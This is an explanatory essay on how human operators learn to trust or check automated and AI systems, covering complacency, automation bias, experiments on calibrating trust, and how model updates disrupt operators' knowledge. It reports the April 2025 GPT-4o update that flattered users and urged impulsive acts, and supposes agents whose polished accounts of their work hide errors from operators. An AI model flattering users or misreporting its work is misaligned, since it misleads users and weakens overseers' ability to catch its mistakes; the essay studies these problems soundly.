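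Inconsistent errors did more damage. In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a certain description and right about all the others. In two other versions, it was right about all the others but wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted in one and 70 per cent in the other. Workers improved over time in all three of these versions. In the last version, Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted and 15 per cent of those that didn't, and there workers barely improved. The share who chose the best action stayed near half.

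The payoffs may partly explain this result. For objects that didn't fit the description, Marvin was now right 85 per cent of the time, just above the 80 per cent at which accepting breaks even. A worker who understood the boundary perfectly would have earned an average of 1 cent on each of these objects, compared with 4 cents in the simplest version, so workers had less reason to learn it.

Still, most real machines probably make errors on both sides of any line an operator could draw. The radar team's machine detects some slow vehicles and misses some fast ones. Bansal and colleagues add that a machine's errors can look random to people because it uses information they can't see. The evidence on this question is thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

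A team can therefore do better with a less accurate machine. The machine in the fog example is right only 95 per cent of the time alone, but its team is right 98.5 per cent of the time because the operator knows when to take over. If another machine is right 97 per cent of the time and makes its errors at random, the operator, who is right 85 per cent of the time, should always accept its answers, and that team is right 97 per cent of the time.

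Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, similarly suggest that a simpler and more consistent AI may do better in a team than a more capable one. They studied people who worked with an AI in a combat game, after planting strange weaknesses in the AI. In one version, it stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this weakness knew when to switch the AI off, and could move their own units to lure enemies out of that quarter so that the AI kept working.

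### What ordinary experience leaves out

Unlike operators of reliable machines, the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study encountered many errors and saw every one. Suppose a machine fails at random, on average once in a thousand uses. The chance that an operator sees no failure in 500 uses is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Another 30 per cent of operators will see exactly one failure, and 9 per cent two or more.

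After those 500 uses, most operators have seen no failures, and the rest have seen failures at least twice as often as the machine's true rate. If operators go by their own experience, some will trust the machine too much and others too little, even though they all reason in the same way about the same machine. The National Academies report that people's trust does tend to split into two groups after a highly reliable machine fails, and that differences in their general willingness to trust do not explain this well. Chance differences in the failures people have seen might explain part of the split, but not among people who have all seen the same failures.

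Wickens calls such failures black swans, because a typical user never sees one and doesn't expect to. Operators could learn more by pooling their records. A thousand operators with 500 uses each would see about 500 failures between them, enough to estimate the failure rate well. But somebody has to collect the reports, and the operators have to believe figures that contradict their own experience.

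An operator also learns little about the cause of a failure from seeing it once. The assembly-line worker had seven explanations to choose from. If a radar operator's situation has 20 conditions, as in the earlier example, any combination of them could be responsible, so one missed truck has more than a million possible explanations. The operator can rule some out by recalling similar cases that went well. For example, if the machine has detected slow trucks in calm weather, slowness alone is not enough to make it fail.

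Operators tend to handle the first failure after a long run of good performance worse than later ones, a pattern known as the first-failure effect. In the example above, even after 500 uses, the next failure will be the first for 61 per cent of the operators. They will have to recognize something they have never seen and respond in a way they have never practised.

### Complacency and automation bias

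People also watch a machine less closely once they have found it reliable. Researchers use the term complacency for checking a machine too little when it seems to work well. According to MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), the American system for reporting aviation incidents defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking at the data behind it.

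Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish complacency from automation bias by the kind of machine error that exposes each. Complacency causes harm when the machine gives no advice and the operator, who is relying on it for a warning, doesn't notice the problem. For example, a complacent operator misses a truck that the radar software failed to flag. Automation bias causes harm when the machine gives wrong advice and the operator follows it, for example by treating a school bus as a threat because the software labeled it one.

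The classic evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people worked at a flight simulator, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability was constant.

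This is compatible with the advice to build machines that fail consistently, because that advice is about making errors predictable. Bansal and colleagues' workers benefited when they could tell which objects Marvin would get wrong. In the flight simulator, only the rate of failure was constant, so people couldn't tell when the next failure would come and had nothing to remind them to keep looking.

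*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that operators become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency therefore need not be a fault of character, and looking away from a reliable machine can be a sensible use of time. If the machine fails once in a thousand uses and each check takes ten seconds, the operator will spend nearly three hours checking for every failure found. That may be worthwhile if the failure would kill someone, but the operator must keep checking hundreds of times without finding anything, while other work with more obvious results is waiting.

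Complacency probably matters more as machines take over more of a task. Wickens describes four stages at which a machine can help: filtering information, diagnosing the situation, recommending what to do, and doing it. The more of this work the machine does, the better the team performs in routine conditions and the worse it performs when the machine fails. A 2013 meta-analysis by Wickens and others found that people were less aware of the situation when the machine did more, even while it was working well.

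### Endsley's conundrum and the ironies of AI

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar claim, which she calls the automation conundrum. The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over when necessary. Endsley calls this knowledge situation awareness, which includes noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next.

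Despite the conundrum, making a machine more reliable can still improve results overall. Suppose a machine fails in 1 per cent of cases and its operator catches 80 per cent of the failures, so 0.2 per cent of cases go wrong. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, and the operator, who now watches it less closely, catches only 20 per cent of its failures. The share of cases that go wrong falls to 0.08 per cent. The danger is that engineers will assume the operator still catches 80 per cent of failures. They would then predict that 0.02 per cent of cases will go wrong, which is a quarter of the true figure.

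Operators are bad at telling when they are out of touch with a situation, so they can't reliably compensate by paying more attention. Endsley says that people behave more cautiously when they think they don't know what is going on, but her meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people felt and how aware they were by objective measures. She attributes this to several causes, including limited feedback and the difficulty of noticing that information is missing.

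Endsley also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency, 21 per cent over-reliance, and 15 per cent mind-wandering and tiredness. Because 46 and 45 per cent add up to less than 100, they could describe two different groups of drivers, so those figures alone don't establish the contradiction she sees between the drivers' belief and the effects they reported. Her partial explanation is more convincing: an autopilot lets drivers look around more, which improves their awareness at some moments, but also lets them stop paying attention, which reduces it at others. Drivers who remember mainly the moments of better awareness will think that the autopilot helps.

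The title of Endsley's paper refers to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automation makes the operator's job harder and more important. Endsley adds five ironies of AI. One of them, that AI was still not very intelligent, is out of date. She wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information it had and predict likely next words, and AI systems have since advanced far beyond that.

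The other four do not depend on AI being weak, and most should become more serious as it improves. In Endsley's view, a more intelligent and adaptive AI is harder to understand, partly because its behaviour may change while people are still learning about it. A more capable AI also weakens the habits people use to compensate for its faults, and its limits and biases are harder to see. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell how trustworthy it is, because fluent prose leaves out cues such as the source and age of the information.

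She gives another reason why people may fail to correct an AI's mistakes. They tend to start from its recommendation and look for information that supports or contradicts it, rather than form an opinion independently. In the fog example, the operator was right 85 per cent of the time when judging alone. An operator who has already seen the machine's answer may do worse than that in fog, so the team may gain less than the calculated 3.5 points.

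In support of these ironies, Endsley offers extensive evidence that people lose awareness when they supervise automation, including a count of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation. The claims about AI are mostly extrapolated from that research. They are plausible, but someone could object that a better AI might also be better at explaining itself or asking for help. Endsley wants developers to build these abilities.

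### What people learn from quick feedback

Several recent experiments give a more hopeful picture of operators. In the experiment from *Learning to Trust* (March 2026) mentioned earlier, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right. Each time, they saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's stated confidence meant. The AI was right half the time.

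The researchers gave different groups AIs with different faults. One AI's confidence was about as high as it should have been, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and one was more confident when it was wrong. This is how often people judged correctly whether the AI was right:

| Type of AI | First ten attempts | Last ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
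| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned within minutes to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough. They had much more trouble with the reversed AI, which was right less often when it was more confident. In the last 20 attempts, 44 per cent of that group still judged no more than 60 per cent of cases correctly, compared with less than 15 per cent in the other groups. Most people expect a confident adviser to be right more often, and many participants never gave up this assumption.

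The researchers described the learning with a simple model. If the AI states a confidence c, the person takes its chance of being right to be v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is the weight given to the stated confidence. After each attempt, the person compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. When c is 50 per cent, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average. At first, people in this group took a stated confidence of 50 per cent to mean about a 65 per cent chance that the AI was right, and by the end about 13 per cent.

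In this model, people learn only when they find out what happened and it surprises them. A machine that is nearly always right rarely surprises them. The participants got feedback after every attempt and saw about 25 errors in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. If a machine failed once in a thousand uses, it would take about 25,000 uses to see that many errors. The researchers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all, but they did not test this.

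Biswas and colleagues also gave feedback every time but found slower learning. Their 240 participants used what appeared to be one AI for three tasks, with ten questions in each. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time when finding grammar errors, 60 per cent when planning trips and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

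The researchers compared these statements with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule. Such a learner might treat an initial belief of 60 per cent as if it came from six successes in ten earlier trials. A further failure would lower it to six in eleven, or about 55 per cent. On average, participants changed their beliefs by about half as much as the ideal learner would.

In August 2026, the same researchers published a second analysis of these data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In 67.3 per cent of cases, the participant's stated belief did not change. When it did, the changes were on average about 95 per cent as large as the ideal learner's. So participants usually left their answer alone and occasionally made close to a full adjustment, rather than typically making a half-sized one.

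The 95 per cent figure leaves out every case in which someone should have changed their answer and did not, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. Biswas and colleagues warn that people's beliefs may change even when their answers do not, because people may round their answers or not bother to move a slider by two points. But some of the participants who never changed an answer probably did fail to learn. Their beliefs were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while the other participants started about as far away and ended about 21 points away.

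Participants changed their answers more often after a surprising result than after an expected one, which fits the model in *Learning to Trust*. They also changed their answers more often in the first three questions of a task than later on. A failure that first appears after months of use may therefore affect an operator's opinion less than the same failure in the first week, though ten questions are too few to establish this.

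People also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Someone who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since a system that does well at one thing may be better than average at another. But carrying opinions over was misleading here, and it would also mislead an operator who trusts an AI's legal advice because it writes good emails.

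Personality also affects how accurate people expect an AI to be before they have any evidence. People's first estimates of the AI's accuracy were about eight points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

In all these experiments, errors were frequent and feedback was immediate and reliable. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw 12 errors in 30 questions. The results suggest that people can learn a good deal about a machine when they see its errors, and that they misjudge reliable machines as much because they lack information as because they reason poorly.

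### Too little reliance after a visible error

People can also react too strongly to an error. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known finding, called algorithm aversion, that people stop using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser. But other researchers have found that people sometimes prefer algorithms to human judgement.

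Giving up a machine after one failure can lead to many more errors. An operator might see one failure in 500 uses and stop using the machine. If the machine really fails once in a thousand uses and the operator is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the operator will now make 150 times as many errors as the machine would have. It would be more sensible to ask what was unusual about the case that failed and take more care with similar ones, but one failure gives little indication of which cases are similar.

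False alarms can have a similar effect. The radar operator, for example, began to ignore cues, and Wickens notes that operators may turn an alarm off. Each false alarm is visible and annoying, but an operator may go months without a real emergency in which the alarm helps.

Anthis and colleagues measured how much errors reduce people's use of a generative AI tool. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each person saw one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

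If the tool's record were all that mattered, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that measure, people undervalued the best version of the tool by 18 cents and the worst by 4. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the descriptions themselves, and some may have doubted their own skill or disliked the risk. Still, people don't seem to have overreacted to the tool's errors, since their bids varied less than its record did. Stated beliefs in Biswas and colleagues' experiment similarly changed less than Bayes' rule requires.

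The average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had expected easy errors to put people off more, because they might seem to show that the tool is unpredictable. AI systems often fail at things that people find easy and succeed at things that people find hard. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear, as with a calculator, which is nothing like a person but has abilities that everybody knows.

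Even a corrected error can reduce trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a term's courses with a simulated human adviser. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but some saw the adviser overlook an invalid course before it was corrected. Those who saw the error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. When an AI assistant caught the mistake, people did not trust the assistant more.

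### When the operator sees only the result

Most of this research concerns people who accept or reject one answer at a time. Many people now give a language-model agent a job that takes hours, such as writing a program or reviewing a set of contracts, and look only at the result. Biswas and colleagues deliberately left longer collaborations out of their experiment, and Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear how far findings about conventional algorithms apply to modern AI. The discussion below is therefore mostly inference from the earlier results.

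An operator who judges an agent by its individual steps may badly overestimate how often it completes the whole job correctly. If a job has 200 steps, each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result, only about 82 per cent of jobs will succeed. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better. But an operator who sees those mistakes in its record may trust it less, if people treat agents as Kim and colleagues' participants treated the adviser. An operator who sees only the result will not know whether it came from a careful process or from luck.

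Feedback is also slower. At two jobs a day, the 50 attempts in *Learning to Trust* would take five working weeks, even if the operator learned the outcome of every job straight away. When a job fails, the operator has to search through hours of work to find out why.

The biggest difference is probably that some errors never come to light, and an operator who hears of no problem will tend to count the job as a success. Suppose one agent gets 10 per cent of its jobs wrong and 80 per cent of its errors are obvious. The operator will notice errors in 8 per cent of jobs. Another agent gets 12 per cent wrong, but writes so well that only 20 per cent of its errors are obvious, so the operator will notice errors in 2.4 per cent. The second agent is worse, but it will seem to make less than a third as many errors as the first.

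This kind of misjudgement can sustain itself. Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of its jobs wrong, each undetected error leads to 20 hours of work later, and an hour's check would find 80 per cent of the errors. Checking a job saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 hours on average, more than the hour it takes. But suppose the operator doesn't check, and later notices only a quarter of the errors. The operator will think that the agent gets 2.5 per cent of its jobs wrong and that a check would save only 0.4 hours. On those figures it makes sense not to check, and without checks the operator will not discover that the figures are wrong.

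Complacency also means something different when the machine is an agent. The operator of a self-driving test car is supposed to watch the road, but people hand long jobs to agents so that nobody has to watch. The agent's operator judges the work only at the end, knowing little about how the agent did it, and often starts from the agent's own fluent account of what it did.

A finished result can be easier to judge than a single step, because people can run a program against tests or look up the sources a report cites without following the steps the agent took. An operator who can check results this way gets feedback nearly as quick and clear as the participants in these experiments did. But when an agent concludes that a contract contains no hidden risks, the operator may find out whether it was right only years later, in court, or never.

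## What happens when the machine changes after deployment?

An operator who has learned where a machine fails can suddenly lose the benefit of that knowledge when the maker installs a new version. In the fog example, the operator is right in 85 per cent of cases and has learned to take over in fog, where the old machine was right only half the time. The maker then releases a version that is always right in fog but right only 70 per cent of the time in rain. Fog and rain each make up 10 per cent of cases, so the machine's overall accuracy rises from 95 to 97 per cent.

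| What the operator does | Team with the old version | Team with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 95% | 97% |
| Takes over in fog | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Takes over in rain | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| Takes over in fog and rain | 97% | 97% |

Although the update made the machine more accurate, it triples the team's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, if the operator keeps taking over in fog. With an operator who had learned nothing and accepted every answer, the team's accuracy would have risen by two percentage points.

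Relearning only brings the team back to 98.5 per cent, its level before the update, so the team never makes up what it loses while the operator is relearning. The update fixed errors in fog that the operator was mostly avoiding already, and added errors in rain that the operator had to learn to avoid.

The team's accuracy may not fully recover. The new errors in rain will show up in about three of every 100 cases, if somebody finds out which answers were wrong. But an operator who handles foggy cases without the machine may never look at its answers in fog, and so never learn that they are now right. That operator ends up taking over in both fog and rain, and the team's accuracy stays at 97 per cent.

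### Four kinds of change

Updates are the most obvious kind of change. A machine may also keep learning in use, build up a memory of one user, or stay the same while its surroundings change. These changes differ in how much of the old test evidence still applies and in whether the operator can notice them.

| What changes | What the old tests still show | How the operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
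| The maker installs a new version | How the old version behaved | From a release note, if there is one |
| The machine learns in use | How it behaved on the day of the test | From its errors, since there is no release date |
| The machine remembers one user | How it treats a new user | By comparing answers with a colleague |
| The surroundings | How it does in each tested condition, but not how often it will fail overall | By watching the surroundings |

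After an update, testers can at least run the old tests again. In ordinary software they can also see which code the programmers changed, and may reasonably keep some confidence in the rest. Retraining can change a neural network's behaviour on any input, so Littlewood's cautious rule of treating a changed program as a new one seems more appropriate for a retrained network.

Memory is a less familiar source of change. Many products built on language models keep notes about a user and give them to the model along with each new question. Because these notes differ, two people who ask the same model the same question can get different answers, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Testers who start with an empty memory learn what a new user will get, but they can't try every memory that a user might build up over a year, and each user sees only their own version of the product.

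When only the surroundings change, every test result still holds for the conditions in which the testers obtained it. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, conclude that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context and that nobody can settle the matter once and for all. Suppose the old fog machine moves to a stretch of coast where fog makes up 30 per cent of cases. The machine's accuracy falls to 85 per cent, and the team's to 95.5 per cent. This is the same figure as after the bad update, but this time the operator's habit of taking over in fog is still the best one available. Although the average is out of date, the operator's picture of the error boundary is still accurate. It fails only if the coast also brings conditions that the operator has never met, such as sea spray on the camera.

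### New errors in place of old ones

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, who built the assembly-line game with Marvin, also used it to study updates. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients.

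Their measure of the problem is a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

If the new version makes no new errors, C is 1 and the update is safe for every user, whatever they believe about the machine. A weaker standard, for a single user, forbids new errors only where that user trusts the machine.

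In the fog example, the old machine is right in 95 of every 100 cases and the new one is right in 92 of those 95, so C is 96.8 per cent. This is the lowest score possible with these accuracies, because the new machine makes only three errors per 100 cases and all three are on cases the old one got right. C will always be high when both machines are accurate, so a high score offers little reassurance. The maker also needs to know whether the few new errors fall where operators have stopped checking.

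To test how updates affect people, the researchers had workers play 150 rounds with Marvin and raised its accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent at round 75. For one group, Marvin's error boundary stayed the same. For another, it shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors. For a third, the boundary changed to include new errors. The third group did worse than it would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to learn the boundary again. Updates without new errors improved the team's results.

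A worker who knew exactly when to accept Marvin's answers would have earned an average of 3.2 cents an object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update was worth about 15 cents to that worker, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting just one of Marvin's new errors. With a milder penalty or a longer game, workers might well have earned more with the updated machine. But heavy penalties for rare mistakes are common in the work that people worry about most.

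#### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Bansal and colleagues then simulated updates on three real datasets, where the models had to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. The old version learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. The researchers tested both logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each version's quality as the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

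| Task | Method | Old version | New version | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

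Every update improved the ranking but lost at least 24 per cent of the old version's correct answers. The models were weak, however. If a new version is right more often than the old one but has a compatibility score of 40 per cent, the old version cannot have been right in more than 62.5 per cent of cases, and a doctor is unlikely to have come to rely on it. The results show that ordinary training does nothing to preserve the old version's correct answers, but they probably exaggerate how many a mature product would lose.

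#### Training for compatibility

Ordinary training ignores the old version altogether. For each example, the model pays a penalty L = −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer, and training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ × D

Here D equals L if the old version got the example right, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. With λ = 4, a poor answer is penalized five times as heavily on an example the old version got right as on one it got wrong. The fog machine's maker could use a large λ to discourage new errors in rain, but would probably have to accept a smaller improvement in fog.

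They also tried training the new model to match the old one's predicted probabilities, but this worked less well. The new model copies the old one's mistakes if it is trained to match it on every example, and matching only the examples the old model got right avoids this but still ties the new model to a weaker model's confidence levels.

On all three datasets, raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. So a maker can avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, but usually not all of them.

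*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends this method by fitting the penalty to each user. In one set of results, choosing a variant for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7 per cent on average, but the gains varied widely, and some variants made it worse on average. The "users" were groups within a dataset, such as husbands and wives, so we can't tell from the results how real operators would fare. Personalizing machines would also give testers many more versions to test.

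### Can people tell whether an update helped?

Operators might not need compatible updates if they could recognise and refuse bad ones. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and a simulated agent that moved around a small grid. The agent gained points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and wasted steps. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected the moves they disliked. Software then chose, from a set of already trained agents, the one that best matched the corrections so far.

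The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. In a control group, everyone got the new agent automatically, and in 65 per cent of comparisons it did better than the old one on average across 18 test grids. The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One group watched them on the grid its members had just corrected, another on a random grid, and a third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

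When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the grid they had corrected kept the better, old agent only 42 per cent of the time, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance. People who saw the most revealing grid kept the old agent 72.7 per cent of the time. When the update was an improvement, the choice of grid made little difference.

Solomon and colleagues explain this mainly by people's tendency to assume that their feedback has helped. That may be part of the explanation, but the first group also saw misleading evidence. They judged better than any other group whether the update had helped on the grid in front of them. But some updates fixed the problem a participant had complained about and made the agent worse elsewhere, which nobody could have seen by watching that one grid. An operator who reports a fault and then checks only whether the maker has fixed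 it would likewise not see whether the update had made the machine worse elsewhere.

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two displays, so asking users which they liked would not have told a maker which one worked. The better display is also harder to produce outside a simulation. The researchers knew how to score any run and could compare the agents on a small set of grids. For a real machine, the maker would have to search the state space again to find the situation where two versions differ most. That search is easier because software can detect a disagreement between two versions even when the right answer is unknown.

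Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people often kept their trust in an AI after an update lowered its performance, though they give no figures. Chance alone could explain some of this, because if a machine goes from two errors per 100 uses to four, its operator still has about a 23 per cent chance of seeing no more than two in the next 100. Solomon and colleagues mention another study in which simply telling people that a model had changed helped restore their trust after it had failed, which is a good result only if the change was an improvement.

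### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, partly because a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Covering arrays are meant to expose this kind of failure, which conditions cause only in combination.

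OpenAI tested the combined version too. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it released this one based on the users' reactions.

Those reactions were poor evidence because a user who asks about a risky plan and gets warm encouragement may well conclude that the model has improved. Most bad updates eventually reduce users' trust in a machine, but this one could have increased it. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to look for a change. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory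 did so broadly. Two people using the same version may therefore have experienced different degrees of sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The damage lasted less than a week because the company was monitoring the model and still had the old version. It promised to test for sycophancy, to treat problems of behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The new tests should catch the same fault if it returns. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to testers who feel that something is wrong, which is probably more useful for catching faults that nobody has thought of.

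### Machines that learn in use

OpenAI could go back because it had a previous version. A machine that learns in use may change a little every day, and its maker may have no obvious version to return to unless somebody has saved copies.

An adaptive machine is also harder to test in principle. The state space of a fixed machine is enormous, but it does not change. An adaptive machine's state includes what it has learned, which depends on everything it has encountered and possibly on the order in which it encountered it. Sparrow and colleagues point out that it is difficult even to predict which states such a machine could reach.

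The operator can make the machine worse without meaning to. Suppose the radar software learns from dismissed cues and becomes less likely to report anything similar. This would work well if the operator dismissed only false alarms. But the operator in the earlier example, worn down by false alarms, also ignored 30 per cent of the real threats that the software reported. The software would learn from those dismissals too, and stop reporting similar trucks. The operator would get fewer cues, find a larger share of them worth acting on, and reasonably think that the software had improved.

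Sparrow and colleagues want testers to ask whether learned behaviour improves performance in the situation that prompted the learning, and whether it lowers performance elsewhere. They suspect engineers will find it easier to build systems that learn without supervision than to assess how well those systems work.

#### When copies diverge

If each copy of a machine learns from its own experience, the copies will gradually diverge, which weakens the evidence from a fleet. Suppose 1,000 identical copies each run 300 times without a failure. By the rule of three, their failure rate is below one in 100,000. If the copies have diverged, each copy's own record supports only a rate below one in 100, and how much the others' records add depends on how similar the copies still are. An operator who moves from one hospital to another may also bring habits that suited the first hospital's copy.

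Divergence also has advantages. Copies that have learned different things are less likely to fail together, and each may suit its own surroundings better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described diagnostic devices that could learn and adapt to local conditions when it argued for more flexible rules. A model trained in large city hospitals might well do better in a rural clinic after adjusting to the clinic's patients and scanners.

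Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, notes that learning systems may change every day, week or month, so one course of training isn't enough for their users. An operator who sees two results a day needs five working weeks to get as much practice as the participants in *Learning to Trust*. If the machine changes monthly, that operator may always be learning about a version that is about to be replaced.

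#### What is on the market

A product's description may not make clear whether it learns by itself. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that regulators are letting medical AI evolve without developers having to restart the approval process. "Self-updating" suggests a device that learns from its own patients, but the description fits equally well if the maker trains each new version and installs it under a plan the FDA has already approved, which is a much more controlled kind of change.

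Devices that use generative AI can change in more ways. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the maker may alter the underlying model, its instructions, how it looks up information, the safeguards around it or the screen the user sees. The maker may not control all of these changes. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that many products rely on another company's AI, which that company may update after the device is on sale. The device maker then relies, much as an operator does, on a machine that somebody else can change.

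In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one of the agency's ideas, which is to assess a device somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, because testing every possible input is impractical. The device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and then be shown to work in real or realistic clinical conditions. We let doctors go on learning for decades after they qualify, but their knowledge changes gradually, whereas a supplier can replace a device's model overnight.

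The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, and notes that the FDA's discussion paper is not yet policy. Monitoring would help with changes that no test before sale could cover, but it finds only errors that someone notices, and a plausible wrong answer about a patient may go unnoticed.

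### Freezing, reviewing and retesting

The simplest way to keep test evidence valid is to allow no changes to the machine after deployment. Aviation regulators have leaned towards this approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only systems that stop learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats AI that has finished learning and AI that learns in operation as separate problems. This caution makes sense because engineers can barely show that a fixed system meets aviation's targets, and they would have little hope of showing it again after every flight.

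Freezing protects only against changes in the machine. A frozen radar still faces new terrain, new vehicles and an enemy who is learning about it.

As a compromise, Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting the machine keep learning but act on what it has learned only after people have reviewed it. This in effect turns learning in use into a series of updates, each with a date and a version to return to. But if 500 copies of the machine each produce one lesson a week and each review takes two hours, the reviews will occupy 25 people full time. The reviewers must also be able to understand what the machine has learned, which may be the harder part. In some uses, the delay could also make the learning pointless. The US military is interested in learning systems for defence against cyberattacks because the threats may change too quickly for people to direct the response.

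Whoever makes the change, testers can rerun the old tests to check whether anything has stopped working, which engineers call regression testing. Suppose the fog machine's testers have 200 cases, with 20 in fog and 20 in rain. The old version typically fails ten of them, all in fog, and the new one fails six, all in rain. The totals show only an improvement, so testers have to compare the versions case by case to see that six cases that used to pass now fail, all for the same reason.

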